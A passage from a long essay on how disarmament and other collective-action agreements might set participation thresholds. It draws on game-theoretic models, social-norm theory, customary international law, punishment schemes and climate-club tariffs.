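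Jang and colleagues say that this result echoes Scott Barrett's 1994 work on international environmental agreements. Such agreements are self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining, but they can have disappointingly few members.

The number two in the example follows from the payoffs, and nobody had to state it. A drafter could try to improve on it by stating four, so that the agreement lapsed unless everyone signed. Each player would then get 26 by signing and 0 by refusing. But if one player refused, the other three could get 17 each by dropping the clause and going ahead. A player who foresaw this would refuse and get 27.

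Version B has the same weakness. If a treaty requires ten signatures and one state refuses, the other nine would get 8 each by disarming anyway and only 2 each by letting the treaty fail. Their threat to let it fail is fully believable only if the required number is four, because the three states left after a refusal would be no better off disarming together than in an arms race. A higher number could bring larger gains (ten signatories would get 9 each, while four get 3), but only if the signatories were willing to reject a smaller treaty that would still benefit them. They do not face that choice in version C, because six disarmed states produce no benefit whatever the treaty says.

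All of this assumes that the parties care only about their own payoffs. Jang and colleagues also study players who want to return kindness, and find that an agreement nobody signs can sometimes bring about full investment where a unanimous agreement can't. In this equilibrium, a player who signed would stop all investment and lower each of the others' payoffs by 26, so the players regard staying out as a great kindness and repay it by investing. This requires the players to understand a great deal, but it suggests that drafters should be careful about replacing an informal arrangement that already works.

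### Commitments that depend on other commitments

Each party could state its own number instead of the group adopting one, but the outcome can still depend on the order in which the parties reconsider their decisions. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Coordinated Cooperation (2018)*, players negotiate before a single game, and each cooperates if at least a certain number of others say that they will. Suppose that X and Y each need one other cooperator, Z needs two, and at first only Y and Z intend to cooperate. If Z reconsiders first, Z sees only Y cooperating and withdraws. If Y reconsiders next, Y sees no other cooperators and withdraws too, so all three defect. But if X reconsiders before Y, X sees Y cooperating and joins, Z then sees two cooperators and rejoins, and all three cooperate.

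Oechssler (2026), in *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments*, removes this dependence on the order of moves by making the statements binding. He builds on a simpler version he published with Reischmann in 2018 and on Jobst Heitzig's 2019 work. Each party states what it will contribute if the others contribute at least a certain total, and a procedure then searches for an outcome that fits everyone's statements. If ten states each declare that they will disarm if the other nine do, the only outcome that fits is for all ten to disarm, so none can comply by waiting for the others.

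The procedure runs over many rounds, and in each round every party makes two statements. One protects what the group has already achieved, and the other can propose something better. Suppose that four states in version B have disarmed and get 3 each, while the six holdouts get 6 each. A holdout can state that it will stay armed if four others disarm, and also that it will disarm if nine others do. If the other holdouts don't make a similar offer, it loses nothing. If they do, everyone can get 9.

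If several outcomes fit, the procedure picks one at random, and if none does, the parties fall back on business as usual. The procedure then rewrites everyone's statements to match the outcome and announces them as the starting point for the next round.

Oechssler proves that this process eventually settles on Pareto optimal outcomes, even if the parties don't know one another's preferences. An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. He assumes that others' contributions never hurt anyone, that parties care about the total contributed, not who contributes, and that some outcome is better than business as usual for everyone who cares what the others do. He also assumes that each party treats the last announced statements as a forecast, responds with something at least as good for itself, and avoids any statement that could leave it worse off than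 it is now. If the parties use the procedure only once, the old equilibrium in which nobody contributes is still possible. Oechssler describes the paper as very preliminary and says the process may be slow.

An outcome can also be Pareto optimal when some states hold out. In version B, the process could stop with eight states disarmed, because the two holdouts would get 10 each and universal disarmament would give them only 9. In version C, it would stop at exactly seven.

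The idea has been tried in a few settings. Oechssler reports that the procedure has worked in laboratory groups of up to fifteen people. He and Georg Weizsäcker also used a variant to raise more than 60,000 euros for Ukraine, in which donors promised to give a certain number of euros if at least that many people promised at least as much. Heitzig cites the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, under which American states conditionally commit to supporting the winner of the national vote for president.

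### Competing to stay out

The most persistent objection to stating the number is that parties will compete to be left out. In version C, the three holdouts get 10 each and the seven signatories get 8 each. Each state therefore has a reason to announce, early and convincingly, that it will never sign. If four states succeed, only six are left to sign and everyone gets 0.

One reply is to make the holdouts contribute in another way. If each of the three paid 1.4 into a fund for the seven, every state would end up with 8.6 and have no reason to prefer either group. But the holdouts would have no reason to pay once the seven had disarmed, so the treaty's entry into force would have to depend on their payments too. It would then require something from all ten states, which brings back the fragility of unanimous agreements.

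When parties are unequal, those that contribute may all be of one size, which is not always helpful. In an example from Chen and colleagues, ten players hold 2 each, five hold 5 each, and a project needs 12. Six small players or three large ones can provide enough, but no mixture of the two is stable. A large player won't give up its 5 unless the total is at least 14.3, and at that level any small player can withdraw its 2 and still leave more than the 12 needed. If the contributions were warheads, a treaty that fixed only the total reduction could have trouble keeping both large and small powers in it.

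### The power of a required party

Requiring every state to sign has the opposite drawback, because the last one can hold out for concessions. Once nine of the ten have signed, they might concede a great deal for the tenth signature, since each stands to gain 8. The treaty could also fail even if all ten governments want it. If each has an independent 5 percent chance of failing to ratify, perhaps because its parliament votes the treaty down, all ten will ratify only about 60 percent of the time, while at least seven almost certainly will.

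Lowering the number weakens the veto but also makes each party less likely to be pivotal, so drafters have to decide which worries them more. If the payoffs make one party indispensable but that party gains too little from success, no choice of number will bring it in, though an outside sponsor might. Chen and colleagues compare a fixed subsidy with matching funds, which add to the project in proportion to what the players contribute, and prove that matching can always achieve cooperation at no greater cost than a fixed subsidy. Oechssler's procedure can succeed despite parties that don't care what the others do, but only if everyone else can still find an outcome they all prefer to business as usual.

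### Who enforces the commitment

The enforcement a stated number needs depends on the game. In version C, if exactly seven states have disarmed, a state that secretly rearms destroys the benefit and gets 0 instead of 8, so each has a reason to keep its word. In version B, a signatory to a treaty with seven members would still gain 2 by cheating, so the stated number gives it a reason to sign but not to comply. Tabarrok assumes that courts will enforce his contracts, and compares the organizer's promise to pay with a lottery's obligation to hand out prizes.

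Oechssler answers that each government can bind itself through national law, and that smaller parties can use refundable deposits. If a government broke its promise, the others would then respond automatically. In version B, a signatory whose cheating released the other six would end up with 2 instead of 6. *Preplay Losing Contracts* describes another possibility, in which players accept penalties for their own defection that take effect only if everyone signs. In version B, a penalty of 3 for staying armed would be enough. A state that saw nine other signatures would get 9 by signing and 2 by refusing. The paper calls signing strictly dominant, but that is a little too strong, since signing makes no difference when there are fewer than nine other signatures.

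These arrangements don't require a world government, but they still need someone to detect violations and someone to carry out the response. A legislature that passes a law committing its country to disarm can also repeal it. If the response is for the other countries to rearm, it protects them only if they can do so quickly enough.

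## The view that the required number can stay open

People follow many conditional rules without knowing how many others have to follow them. Concertgoers, for example, join a standing ovation once enough others are on their feet. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* lists applause, jaywalking and pick-up volleyball among the behaviors that Schelling's models cover. Disarmament might work the same way, with each government disarming when it judged that enough others had.

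### Conventions and social norms

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis analyzed conventions such as driving on the right. By his definition, almost everyone conforms to a convention, almost everyone expects almost everyone else to conform, and almost everyone prefers that any one more person conform, as long as almost everyone does. Lewis gave no figure for "almost everyone" and allowed that conventions come in degrees.

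His condition about one more person limits what the analogy can show. Version A, the assurance game, meets it, because once nearly all ten states have disarmed, both the last state and the others gain when it joins. In version B, the prisoner's dilemma, the last state would lose 2 by joining. In version C, the threshold public good, an eighth state would lose 2 and add nothing for the others.

In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), Cristina Bicchieri defines social norms for situations where interests partly conflict. A rule is a social norm if a "sufficiently large subset" of a population knows it and prefers to follow it, provided they believe both that a sufficiently large subset follows it and that a sufficiently large subset expects them to follow it too. Bicchieri and Sontuoso, in *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, call these empirical beliefs and normative expectations. On Bicchieri's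 account, a norm can exist even if nobody follows it, because everyone who would follow it expects the others not to. Ten armed states could therefore share a norm of disarmament while all of them stay armed.

Other definitions are just as loose. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Norms in the Wild* explains Bicchieri's empirical expectations in terms of what "the preponderance of folk" do, and *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems* collects definitions that refer to a "critical mass", an "adequate number" and "some significant threshold". Ross, Stirling and Tummolini (2024) write in *Modeling Norm-Governed Communities with Conditional Games* that almost all models of norms now make conformity depend on what others do. They suspect that only a very unusual person would keep following a burdensome norm while expecting nobody else to. If they are right, the required number is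 above zero for nearly everyone, but its exact value remains open.

### Customary international law

Some legal rules also have no fixed number of states that must follow them before they become binding. Customary international law consists of rules that states follow because they believe the law requires it, and it can bind a state that never signed a treaty. In the North Sea Continental Shelf cases (1969), Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed along a line equally distant from the neighboring coasts, which would have left West Germany with a small share. West Germany had signed but not ratified a 1958 convention containing this rule. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that the rule had become custom and applied to West Germany anyway.

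The International Court of Justice disagreed. It held that state practice had to be "both extensive and virtually uniform" and had to include the states whose interests the rule specially affected. It called the number of ratifications respectable but hardly sufficient, and did not say how many would have been enough. The parties had also cited about fifteen boundaries that followed the rule, but the court saw no evidence that the states had drawn them because they felt legally obliged to.

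In 2018 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted conclusions on how to identify custom. Practice must be "sufficiently widespread and representative, as well as consistent", but the commission again gave no figure. A state that objects openly while a rule is forming, and keeps objecting, is not bound by it.

This vagueness is workable in customary law partly because a court can decide afterwards whether enough states had joined in, and West Germany could wait for that judgment. But a government deciding whether to scrap its missiles needs the answer beforehand.

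### A number used only to choose the rule

In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), Brad Hooker proposes a form of rule consequentialism in which an act is wrong if it violates the code whose acceptance by the overwhelming majority of people would have the best expected results. He sets the majority at 90 percent and admits that any precise figure is somewhat arbitrary. He wants it below 100 because a code designed for perfect compliance would have no rules for dealing with people who don't comply. The figure helps select the code, but a person's duty to follow the code doesn't depend on 90 percent of others complying first.

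Michael Ridge replied in 2006 that there is no good reason to single out one acceptance rate. His variable-rate alternative averages a code's expected results over every level of acceptance from 0 to 100 percent.

The two tests can give different results in version A. Suppose that nine of the ten states accept the rule "disarm" and the tenth stays armed. The average payoff is 7.85, compared with 6.5 if every state stays armed. The rule "disarm if at least seven others do" also yields 7.85, provided the nine act on it together, so the two rules tie at 90 percent acceptance. But averaged over every number of adherents from none to ten, "disarm" yields 6.25, which is worse than staying armed, and the conditional rule yields about 6.9.

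So Ridge's test favors the conditional rule without requiring anyone to guess how many states will accept it. A critic could object that his average gives a world with one adherent as much weight as a world with nine. But the winning rule still specifies a number, seven. Ridge's argument supports leaving the level of acceptance open when choosing a rule, which is different from leaving the number out of the rule.

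### Parties with different thresholds

Parties may differ in how many others must disarm before they will. A state with weak neighbors might require only two, while a more exposed state waits for eight, so any single number will be too high for some and too low for others. Granovetter argued that because of such differences, even someone who knew everyone's preferences could not predict the outcome just by counting them.

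The earlier example of ten states with thresholds from 0 to 9 is a smaller version of his example of a hundred people who might riot. If their thresholds run from 0 to 99, all hundred riot. If the person with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, only one person riots, although the average threshold has barely changed.

The outcome can change even if the average threshold does not. Granovetter also considered thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When their standard deviation, which measures how widely they are spread, rises from 12 to 13, the number of people who end up acting rises from about four in a hundred to all hundred. A government that knew its rivals' average threshold exactly would still not know whether disarmament was about to spread.

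Drafters cannot find the tipping point by asking how many others the typical state wants to disarm with it. That seems a good reason not to state a number, but they may not need to find the tipping point. Take ten states with thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. If they only watch one another, one state disarms and nine wait. If a treaty instead takes effect at seven signatures, the seven states with thresholds of 6 or less can all sign, because each will have six others beside it. The remaining three then join one after another.

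Any requirement from three signatures to ten would have the same result, so this view is right that the exact figure hardly matters. But it is very important to set one, because it lets several states move at once. In the crowd whose thresholds have a standard deviation of 12, about a dozen people acting together would bring in everyone else.

### Groups that end up near none or near all

A more promising argument is that many groups have no stable outcome in the middle. Morsky and Akçay's *False beliefs can bootstrap cooperative communities through social norms* models a community whose members cooperate once a large enough share of the others do. If the personal thresholds cluster around 50 percent, the share of cooperators settles above 99 percent or below 1 percent. It rises if it starts at 60 percent and falls if it starts at 40 percent. We can therefore predict where a group will end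 up without knowing its exact tipping point, unless the group is close to it.

Version A has the same shape, since its only equilibria are "all disarm" and "none disarm". Version C differs because its successful equilibrium has exactly seven of the ten states disarmed. If the thresholds in Morsky and Akçay's model cluster around 70 percent instead of 50, cooperation falls to near zero, the only stable outcome, even when everyone starts out cooperating. The argument also provides no way for a group with little or no cooperation to get past the middle levels.

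Without a stated number, a lot depends on what parties believe about one another. Morsky and Akçay found that exaggerated reports of cooperation can get it started, and that it can continue after members learn the truth. One of their examples is Morpheus, a file-sharing program that concealed how little most users shared by displaying only the total number of users and files. A government could likewise overstate how many of its rivals had disarmed, but a state that disarmed on false information would be in much more danger than a misled Morpheus user.

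People who can see one another may not need a set number or a report to act together. Bruggeman, Weenink and Mak (2021), in *Intergroup violence in bursts or fizzles*, coded videos of street fights involving 59 groups. In 23 groups, at least half the members started fighting almost at once, while in 21 only one member fought. The researchers criticize threshold models for assuming that everyone knows exactly how many others have joined. In their own model, the outcome depends on the share of members who won't fight whatever happens. They predicted that sudden collective violence would not break out if this share exceeded one third, and they report strong support for the model in the videos. The one-third figure, however, depends on payoffs that they chose as a first approximation.

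For disarmament, this suggests that the number of committed holdouts may be more informative than the number of states that have already disarmed. In version A, three holdouts out of ten are enough to leave the others with no individual reason to disarm. However, governments can't observe each other's missile silos as easily as young men in a street can see what the others are doing.

### When uncertainty makes more parties contribute

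Later parties can infer from a stated figure that the others don't need them. In version C, a state that knows seven are enough and sees seven disarmed will keep its arms. If nobody knows how many are enough, an eighth state might reasonably think it could make the difference.

Michael McBride worked out when this helps in *Discrete Public Goods Under Threshold Uncertainty* (2006). As before, a state in version C gains by disarming only if its chance of being pivotal is above 20 percent, the cost of 2 divided by the benefit of 10. The table applies the same reasoning to the ten states and shows how many disarm in the most successful equilibrium if every threshold in the range is equally likely.

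| Provision threshold | Chance of each value | Number that disarm if success is worth 10 | Number that disarm if success is worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 for certain | 100% | 7 | 7 |
| 6, 7 or 8 | 33% | 8 | 8 |
| Anything from 4 to 10 | 14% | 0 | 10 |

A little uncertainty leads an eighth state to disarm. With a lot of uncertainty, each state's chance of being decisive falls to one in seven, and no state disarms unless success is worth more than 14. McBride similarly finds that, for a large class of cases, more uncertainty raises contributions if the benefit is valuable enough and can lower them otherwise.

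Avoiding a nuclear war is presumably valuable enough, so the theory gives this view some support. But experiments have often found that uncertainty about the threshold does harm. The predicted benefit also depends on states not knowing the threshold. Leaving the number out of a treaty will not make an eighth state feel needed if its own analysts can work out that seven are enough. In version B, leaving the number open also gives up the main advantage of stating it, which is that a state can be pivotal.

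### Which parties have joined

A count can also mislead because it treats all parties alike. Seven disarmed states might never have owned a missile between them. The International Court of Justice avoided this problem by asking about the states that the rule specially affected, and the International Law Commission's commentary also gives weight to states that are particularly involved in the activity. (It adds that "specially affected" does not mean powerful.)

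The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink made a similar point in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). They thought a new norm seldom spreads quickly until about a third of states have adopted it, but that some states matter much more than others. In the campaign against land mines, a state that neither made nor used them was not critical, but the decisions of France and Britain, which both produced them, could well have been influential.

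This is a good reason not to rely on a number alone. But a treaty can require seven signatures, including those of the two states with the largest arsenals. That gives those two states a veto. An open standard is more flexible because it lets the others decide later that they can manage without one of them, but they may not all decide this at the same time.

### The excuse that not enough have joined yet

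If a rule names no number, a government that never intends to disarm can always answer that too few others have done so, and its rivals will have trouble proving otherwise. Ross and colleagues point out that people's choices reveal a conditional preference only when its condition holds. Until eight other states have disarmed, a state that would disarm after eight others behaves exactly like one that never would.

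With a treaty, it becomes clear sooner which governments are sincere and which are making excuses. If the treaty takes effect only when all ten states have signed, a government that refuses to sign can't plausibly claim that it was waiting for more states to join. If the required number is left open, sincere governments may start to suspect one another of making excuses, which gives each of them a better reason to wait.

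### Why matters of degree are hard to coordinate on

Even governments that trusted one another's motives could fail to coordinate. In *Why norms are categorical*, Hoffman, Yoeli and colleagues (2018) ask why governments punish the use of chemical weapons but have no comparable rule about the number of civilians a ruler kills. They imagine a norm under which France and the United States should impose sanctions on Syria if its government has killed more than 1 percent of its civilians. Each of the two countries wants to impose sanctions only if the other does, and each makes its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the deaths.

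Suppose the American estimate is barely above 1 percent. The French estimate is then about as likely to be below 1 percent as above it, so the United States should expect about a one-in-two chance that France acts. In one of the paper's examples, a government gets 4 if both impose sanctions, 0 if it does so alone, 2 if it abstains while the other acts, and 4 if both abstain. At even odds, acting is worth 2 on average and abstaining 3, so the United States abstains.

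France can foresee this, so it will not act on an estimate barely above 1 percent either. The line that the two governments use therefore moves up a little. The same reasoning applies at the new line, so it keeps moving up until neither government would impose sanctions whatever its estimate. If the payoffs favor acting at even odds, the line moves down until both always impose sanctions. Yoeli, Dalkiran and colleagues also prove in *The Emergence of Categorical Norms* that the two governments cannot solve the problem by using different lines.

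Disarmament can unravel in the same way. Suppose the ten states in version A plan to disarm once international tension falls below a certain level, and each estimates the tension from its own intelligence reports. A state whose estimate is exactly at that level has no idea how many of the other nine estimates are below it, so it should treat every number from none to nine as equally likely. On average 4.5 others will disarm, so disarming is worth 4.5 and staying armed is worth 6.5. The state therefore stays armed, and the others can predict that it will.

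This objection is usually made against vague standards, but it can also apply to standards that state a number. The imaginary norm about Syria contains an exact figure but still fails because each government has to measure the deaths for itself. The same problem arises for a rule that applies once seven states have destroyed their missiles, if every government depends on its own spies to count them. It does not arise for a treaty that requires seven signatures, because signatures are public.

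The problem is milder if the quantity comes in a few large steps. Hoffman and colleagues found that when it can take ten values and estimates can be off by one, a threshold can hold if the confidence a party needs in the other is between 33 and 67 percent. With twenty values and errors of up to two, the range narrows to 40 to 60 percent. States that can count their disarmed rivals to within one might therefore be able to maintain a threshold. A threshold can also last if the quantity affects the payoffs strongly enough, as the number of armed rivals surely does. But then the payoffs determine the only threshold that can last, which may not be the best one for the group.

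### Public events and categorical triggers

One remedy is to give everyone the same evidence. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that France and the United States could enforce a limit on civilian deaths if they committed to reviewing all the estimates together at the United Nations. They also give the example of a norm that Harvard students wear flip-flops only when the thermometer over Harvard Square reads 95 or more. Governments could dismantle missiles in front of shared inspectors who published a running count. Each government would then know how many had disarmed and that its rivals had seen the same figure. Without a stated number, however, they could still disagree about whether enough had disarmed.

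Another remedy is to replace the quantity with a yes-or-no question. Suppose that a ruler uses chemical weapons with a probability of 20 percent and that two governments each test for residue, with each test wrong 5 percent of the time. If one government finds residue, there is a 79 percent chance that the other has found it too. If it finds none, that chance is about 6 percent. Neither result leaves a government near even odds, so there is no borderline case from which the norm can unravel.

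A disarmament rule could use such triggers and need no number. It could come into effect when a named rival opened its bases to inspectors, and it could treat any state that kept warheads as a holdout, whether it had kept one or a thousand. This would make coordination easier but would ignore differences that matter. Hoffman and colleagues mention critics who asked why President Obama considered war over Syria's chemical weapons after doing little while the Syrian government killed roughly 100,000 civilians. They reply that the norm against chemical weapons is a poor proxy for protecting civilians, but that governments can sustain it.

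Even a categorical rule may not hold when the stakes are high. Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, examines General George Marshall's proposal to use chemical weapons against the Japanese in 1945. He argues that a weapons taboo can stop constraining decision-makers when it conflicts with another norm they accept.

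## The view that holdouts must be made to pay

If even a taboo can fail when the stakes are high, a conditional disarmament rule may need penalties to enforce it. A state that gains by keeping its weapons will probably keep them, whatever participation threshold a treaty sets, unless someone penalizes it for doing so.

### Hobbes's sword and the Foole

In *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Common-Wealth*, the seventeenth chapter of *Leviathan*, Hobbes again doubts promises that no power enforces, saying that covenants without the sword are merely words. In chapter 15, *Of Other Lawes of Nature*, he says that the punishment must exceed the benefit people expect from breaking the covenant. In version B, the prisoner's dilemma among ten states, that means a fine of more than 2.

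Hobbes then answers the Foole, who would keep or break his covenants according to which benefited him more. The Foole accepts that others call such breaches unjust, but asks whether injustice might sometimes be reasonable, particularly when the gain is so great that a man can ignore what others say about him or can do to him. His example is a man who seizes a kingdom. The equivalent in arms control is a state that cheats on a treaty and gets so far ahead that its former partners can't punish it.

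Hobbes gives two answers. The first is that a gamble that can be expected to end in ruin is unreasonable even if it happens to succeed. The second is the argument about allies that Piirimäe drew on. Nobody survives without allies, and a known deceiver keeps his only through their mistake, which he has no right to count on. Hobbes adds that a successful rebel teaches others to rebel against him in turn.

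How well these answers work depends on the chance of getting caught. Moehler gives the Foole a payoff of 6 for cheating undetected and −2 if the sovereign catches and kills him, compared with 4 for mutual cooperation. With a 3/8 chance of detection, cheating is worth 3 on average, and the Foole is in an assurance game. Any chance above 1/4 would bring the average value of cheating below 4.

A holdout may never have signed anything, however, and Hobbes defines injustice as breaking a covenant, so by his definition it commits none. But his fifth law of nature tells people to accommodate themselves to one another. He says society may cast out someone who stubbornly keeps things that he doesn't need and others do, and he holds that person guilty of the war that follows. This would justify penalties on a state that refused to give up superfluous weapons, but nearly every government with a large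 arsenal says it needs its weapons.

### How penalties change the payoffs

States have no sovereign to fine them, so they would have to penalize one another. Suppose in version B each disarmed state imposes a loss of 0.5 on each holdout, perhaps by restricting trade. If *m* others have disarmed, a holdout now gets *m* + 2 − 0.5*m*, or 2 + 0.5*m*, while a state that disarms gets *m*. The two are equal when *m* is four, and disarming is better when it is five or more.

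Punishing usually costs something too. In the last column of the table, a punisher pays 0.2 for each holdout that remains.

| Others that disarm (*m*) | Stay armed, no penalties | Stay armed, all *m* punish | Disarm without punishing | Disarm and punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −1.8 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 7 | 4.5 | 5 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 5.4 |
| 9 | 11 | 6.5 | 9 | 9 |

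If states lose nothing by punishing, the penalties turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If all ten states disarm, each gets 9 and would get only 6.5 by rearming. If all stay armed, each gets 2 and would get 0 by disarming alone. A sovereign's fine gives even the first state a reason to disarm, but a penalty imposed by disarmed states is weakest when there are few of them. So such penalties can keep a group disarmed much more easily than they can get it to disarm.

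If every state that disarms must also punish, the personal threshold rises from five others to six. But when six others have disarmed, a state gets a payoff of 6 if it disarms and leaves the punishment to them, compared with 5.4 if it does its share. Complying with a rule while leaving others to enforce it is called second-order free-riding. If every disarming state did this, nobody would punish holdouts and the original prisoner's dilemma would return.

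The temptation disappears once everyone has disarmed, since there is nobody left to punish and a state loses nothing by being ready to. But a state that would punish a holdout and one that never would then both get 9, so their neighbors can't tell them apart, and the number of willing punishers could fall without anyone noticing. This is a problem because a state considering rearming must expect punishment from at least five others before it clearly stands to lose. If only three would punish it, it would gain 0.5.

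### Punishing only when enough others will

An early punisher is in a particularly bad position because it faces many holdouts and has nobody to share the burden with. In *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) suggest that it should wait. They say that people in most earlier models punished automatically and alone, whereas studies of small societies describe people who gossip about an offender first and act together if they expect punishment to work.

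In their model, groups of 18 people interact for 25 rounds on average. In the first round, potential punishers signal their willingness to punish, at some loss to themselves. They cooperate, and punish anyone who doesn't, only if enough others signal too. So the punishers also follow a conditional rule, and when they are rare they lose only what they gave up to signal. That loss has to be large enough to deter liars, who would signal to trigger the punishment and then leave others to carry it out.

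Boyd and colleagues also assume that punishers lose less by punishing when there are more of them. In their main calculations, each punisher's loss falls with the square of the number of punishers, so each of ten punishers loses a hundredth of what a lone punisher would, and the ten together lose a tenth. If the total loss didn't fall in this way, punishment would have to be much more common before it could sustain itself.

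The result is a stable mixture of punishers and nonpunishers. Second-order free-riders can enter the population, but they don't drive out the punishers, because some groups have exactly as many punishers as they need, and cooperation in those groups would collapse if one of them stopped. When punishment requires at least four of the 18 group members to take part, groups achieve about two thirds of the gains that higher requirements would bring.

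The same idea works in version B. Suppose a pact binds its members to disarm and to penalize every holdout, but lapses if it has fewer than six members. With exactly six members, any state that stayed armed would lose at least 2.5 in penalties, so all ten disarm. The other four states disarm without promising to punish anyone, but none of the six can gain by doing the same, because a member that withdrew beforehand would end the pact and get 2 instead of 9. This is again a threshold public good, with punishment as the contribution, so the states would still have to settle which six took on the duty.

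A population in which nobody punishes is also stable in the model if groups form at random. Rare punishers can spread only if group members resemble one another slightly more than chance would predict, as relatives do, and if cooperation is valuable enough. States don't reproduce, but a bloc of like-minded allies might provide the needed similarity. A more serious limitation for disarmament is that the targets of punishment in the model don't retaliate. *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators* (2014) raises this objection, and holdouts that keep their weapons are well placed to retaliate.

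### Fining those who break a pledge

A standing institution could do the punishing instead, and could act only when enough players have committed. *Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives* (Flores and Han, 2024) simulates 10,000 players on a grid who interact in groups of five. Each player decides whether to pledge a contribution. The institution fines players who pledge and then fail to contribute, but only if enough members of their group pledged.

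Heavy fines increased cooperation most when the quorum was four or five of the five members. With a low quorum, the players who survived were mainly those who had never pledged, so the institution had hardly anyone to fine. Weak fines did best with an intermediate quorum. (The institution also divides a fixed total among the offenders. Five cheats in one group would each pay a fifth of what a lone cheat would, which makes mass cheating fairly cheap.)

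These fines fall only on players who break a pledge, not on those who refuse to make one. A treaty built this way would give its members a reason to comply but could also give outsiders a reason not to join. At some settings, the simulated population cycled among three strategies. Players who pledged and cheated displaced those who kept their pledges, players who refused to pledge then displaced the cheats because they paid no fines, and pledge-keepers then displaced the refusers. A high quorum helps because a player who refuses to pledge may then prevent the agreement they would have exploited.

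### Penalties that profit the punisher

Second-order free-riding would disappear if punishing were profitable. If a disarmed state in version B gained 0.1 from each holdout it penalized instead of losing 0.2, it would do better to punish than not to. It would also prefer to disarm once three others had done so, instead of waiting for six. Economists who study climate treaties think tariffs can have this effect.

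Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, distinguishes internal from external penalties. An internal penalty uses only the moves of the original game, as when countries respond to a polluter by polluting more themselves. It hurts the countries that impose it, and they may not go through with it. An external penalty comes from some other relationship, such as a duty on the exports of a country that refuses to protect whales. Nordhaus reports that Scott Barrett, whose work on self-enforcing treaties found that they tend to be small, reviewed the existing treaties for global public goods. Barrett concluded that very few had got countries to do much more than they would have done anyway, and that the ones that succeeded included external penalties. (The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the Chemical Weapons Convention both restrict trade with outsiders.)

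Nordhaus proposes a club whose members keep their domestic price of carbon dioxide emissions above an agreed minimum and put a uniform tariff on all imports from nonmembers. He tested four target prices with tariffs from 0 to 10 percent, using a model that divides the world into 15 regions. In one example the target is $25 a ton, the other high-income countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to follow. The figures are U.S. gains and losses in billions of dollars a year.

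| | Climate effects, net of costs | Trade effects with a 4% tariff | Total with the tariff |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States joins | −1.2 | 36.7 | 35.5 |
| United States stays out | 7.0 | −15.6 | −8.6 |

The United States is $8.2 billion better off staying out if there is no tariff, but $44.1 billion better off joining if there is one. Most of the change comes from the money it makes by taxing the remaining outsiders, but the threat alone would be enough. Even if it earned nothing from its tariffs, the United States would be $7.4 billion better off joining than paying the penalty.

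Without a tariff, no region joined the club at any target price. With a target of $25, tariffs of 3 percent or more captured all the potential gains from cooperation, and with a target of $50, tariffs of 5 percent captured nearly all of them. With a target of $100, some regions stayed out even at a tariff of 10 percent, and at medium tariffs the average world carbon price was lower than with a target of $50. Cutting emissions that far was so expensive that most regions preferred to pay the tariff, and with few members the club had little trade to withhold.

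Tariffs also help somewhat with starting a club. Nordhaus estimates that the United States would gain $23 billion a year by forming a club alone with a 2 percent tariff. But his model assumes that outsiders never retaliate, which is hard to believe when one country is taxing everyone else's exports. He acknowledges that the tariffs would conflict with existing trade law and wants governments to amend it to permit them and forbid retaliation, but those amendments would also need to be enforced.

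Tariffs are attractive for disarmament because a state needs no weapons to levy them. A bigger worry is that the penalty may be too small. A government that believes its survival depends on its missiles might accept a 4 percent tariff rather than give them up, much as regions in Nordhaus's model accepted tariffs rather than adopt a carbon price of $100 a ton.

### What follows detection

A penalty deters only if a would-be violator expects others to impose it. In "After Detection—What?" (Foreign Affairs, January 1961), Fred Iklé complained that the debate on arms control was mostly about how to detect violations. He argued that a state might cheat even knowing it would be caught, if it thought it could discourage, evade or absorb the response. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he had sorted the possible consequences of a violation into world opinion, the injured country's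 political reaction, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without the treaty, and measures that go further.

Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, summarizes Iklé's doubts about three responses to a detected violation. Iklé thought that pressure from world opinion fades too quickly. He thought economic and political sanctions are unlikely to work without military measures, and are hard to keep up because the injured country may have more promising policies that it doesn't want to jeopardize. He also considered merely restoring the old balance a weak deterrent. The violator can reason "heads you lose, tails we're even", since it gains if it gets away with cheating and otherwise ends up where it would have been anyway.

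Whether that reasoning is sound depends on how much the violator values the treaty. In version B, a state gets 9 if all ten stay disarmed and 11 if it cheats successfully, but 2 if the others catch it and go back to the arms race. It should comply if it thinks the chance of being caught and answered is above about 22 percent. For a state that values universal disarmament at only 2.5 and could get 4.5 by cheating, the chance would have to be above 80 percent. So restoration can deter states that would lose a lot if the treaty collapsed, but it won't do much to restrain a state that cares little for the treaty.

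Iklé therefore wanted responses that left the violator worse off than if there had never been a treaty. The injured states would have to show that they were ready to spend more on defense and to risk faster military competition, which he called a double sacrifice. In a treaty with many members, each has a reason to leave that sacrifice to someone else. Members may not help with enforcement when a violation doesn't endanger them. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took little interest in North Korea's violations, while East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's.

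Members can also avoid punishing a violator by disputing the evidence. After the Reagan administration failed to convince its allies that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, many of them doubted later American claims. Roberts adds that some governments must have found it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to join in punitive measures. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2009), the problem of what to do after detecting a violation was still unsolved almost half a century after Iklé's article.

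### Holdouts too strong to punish

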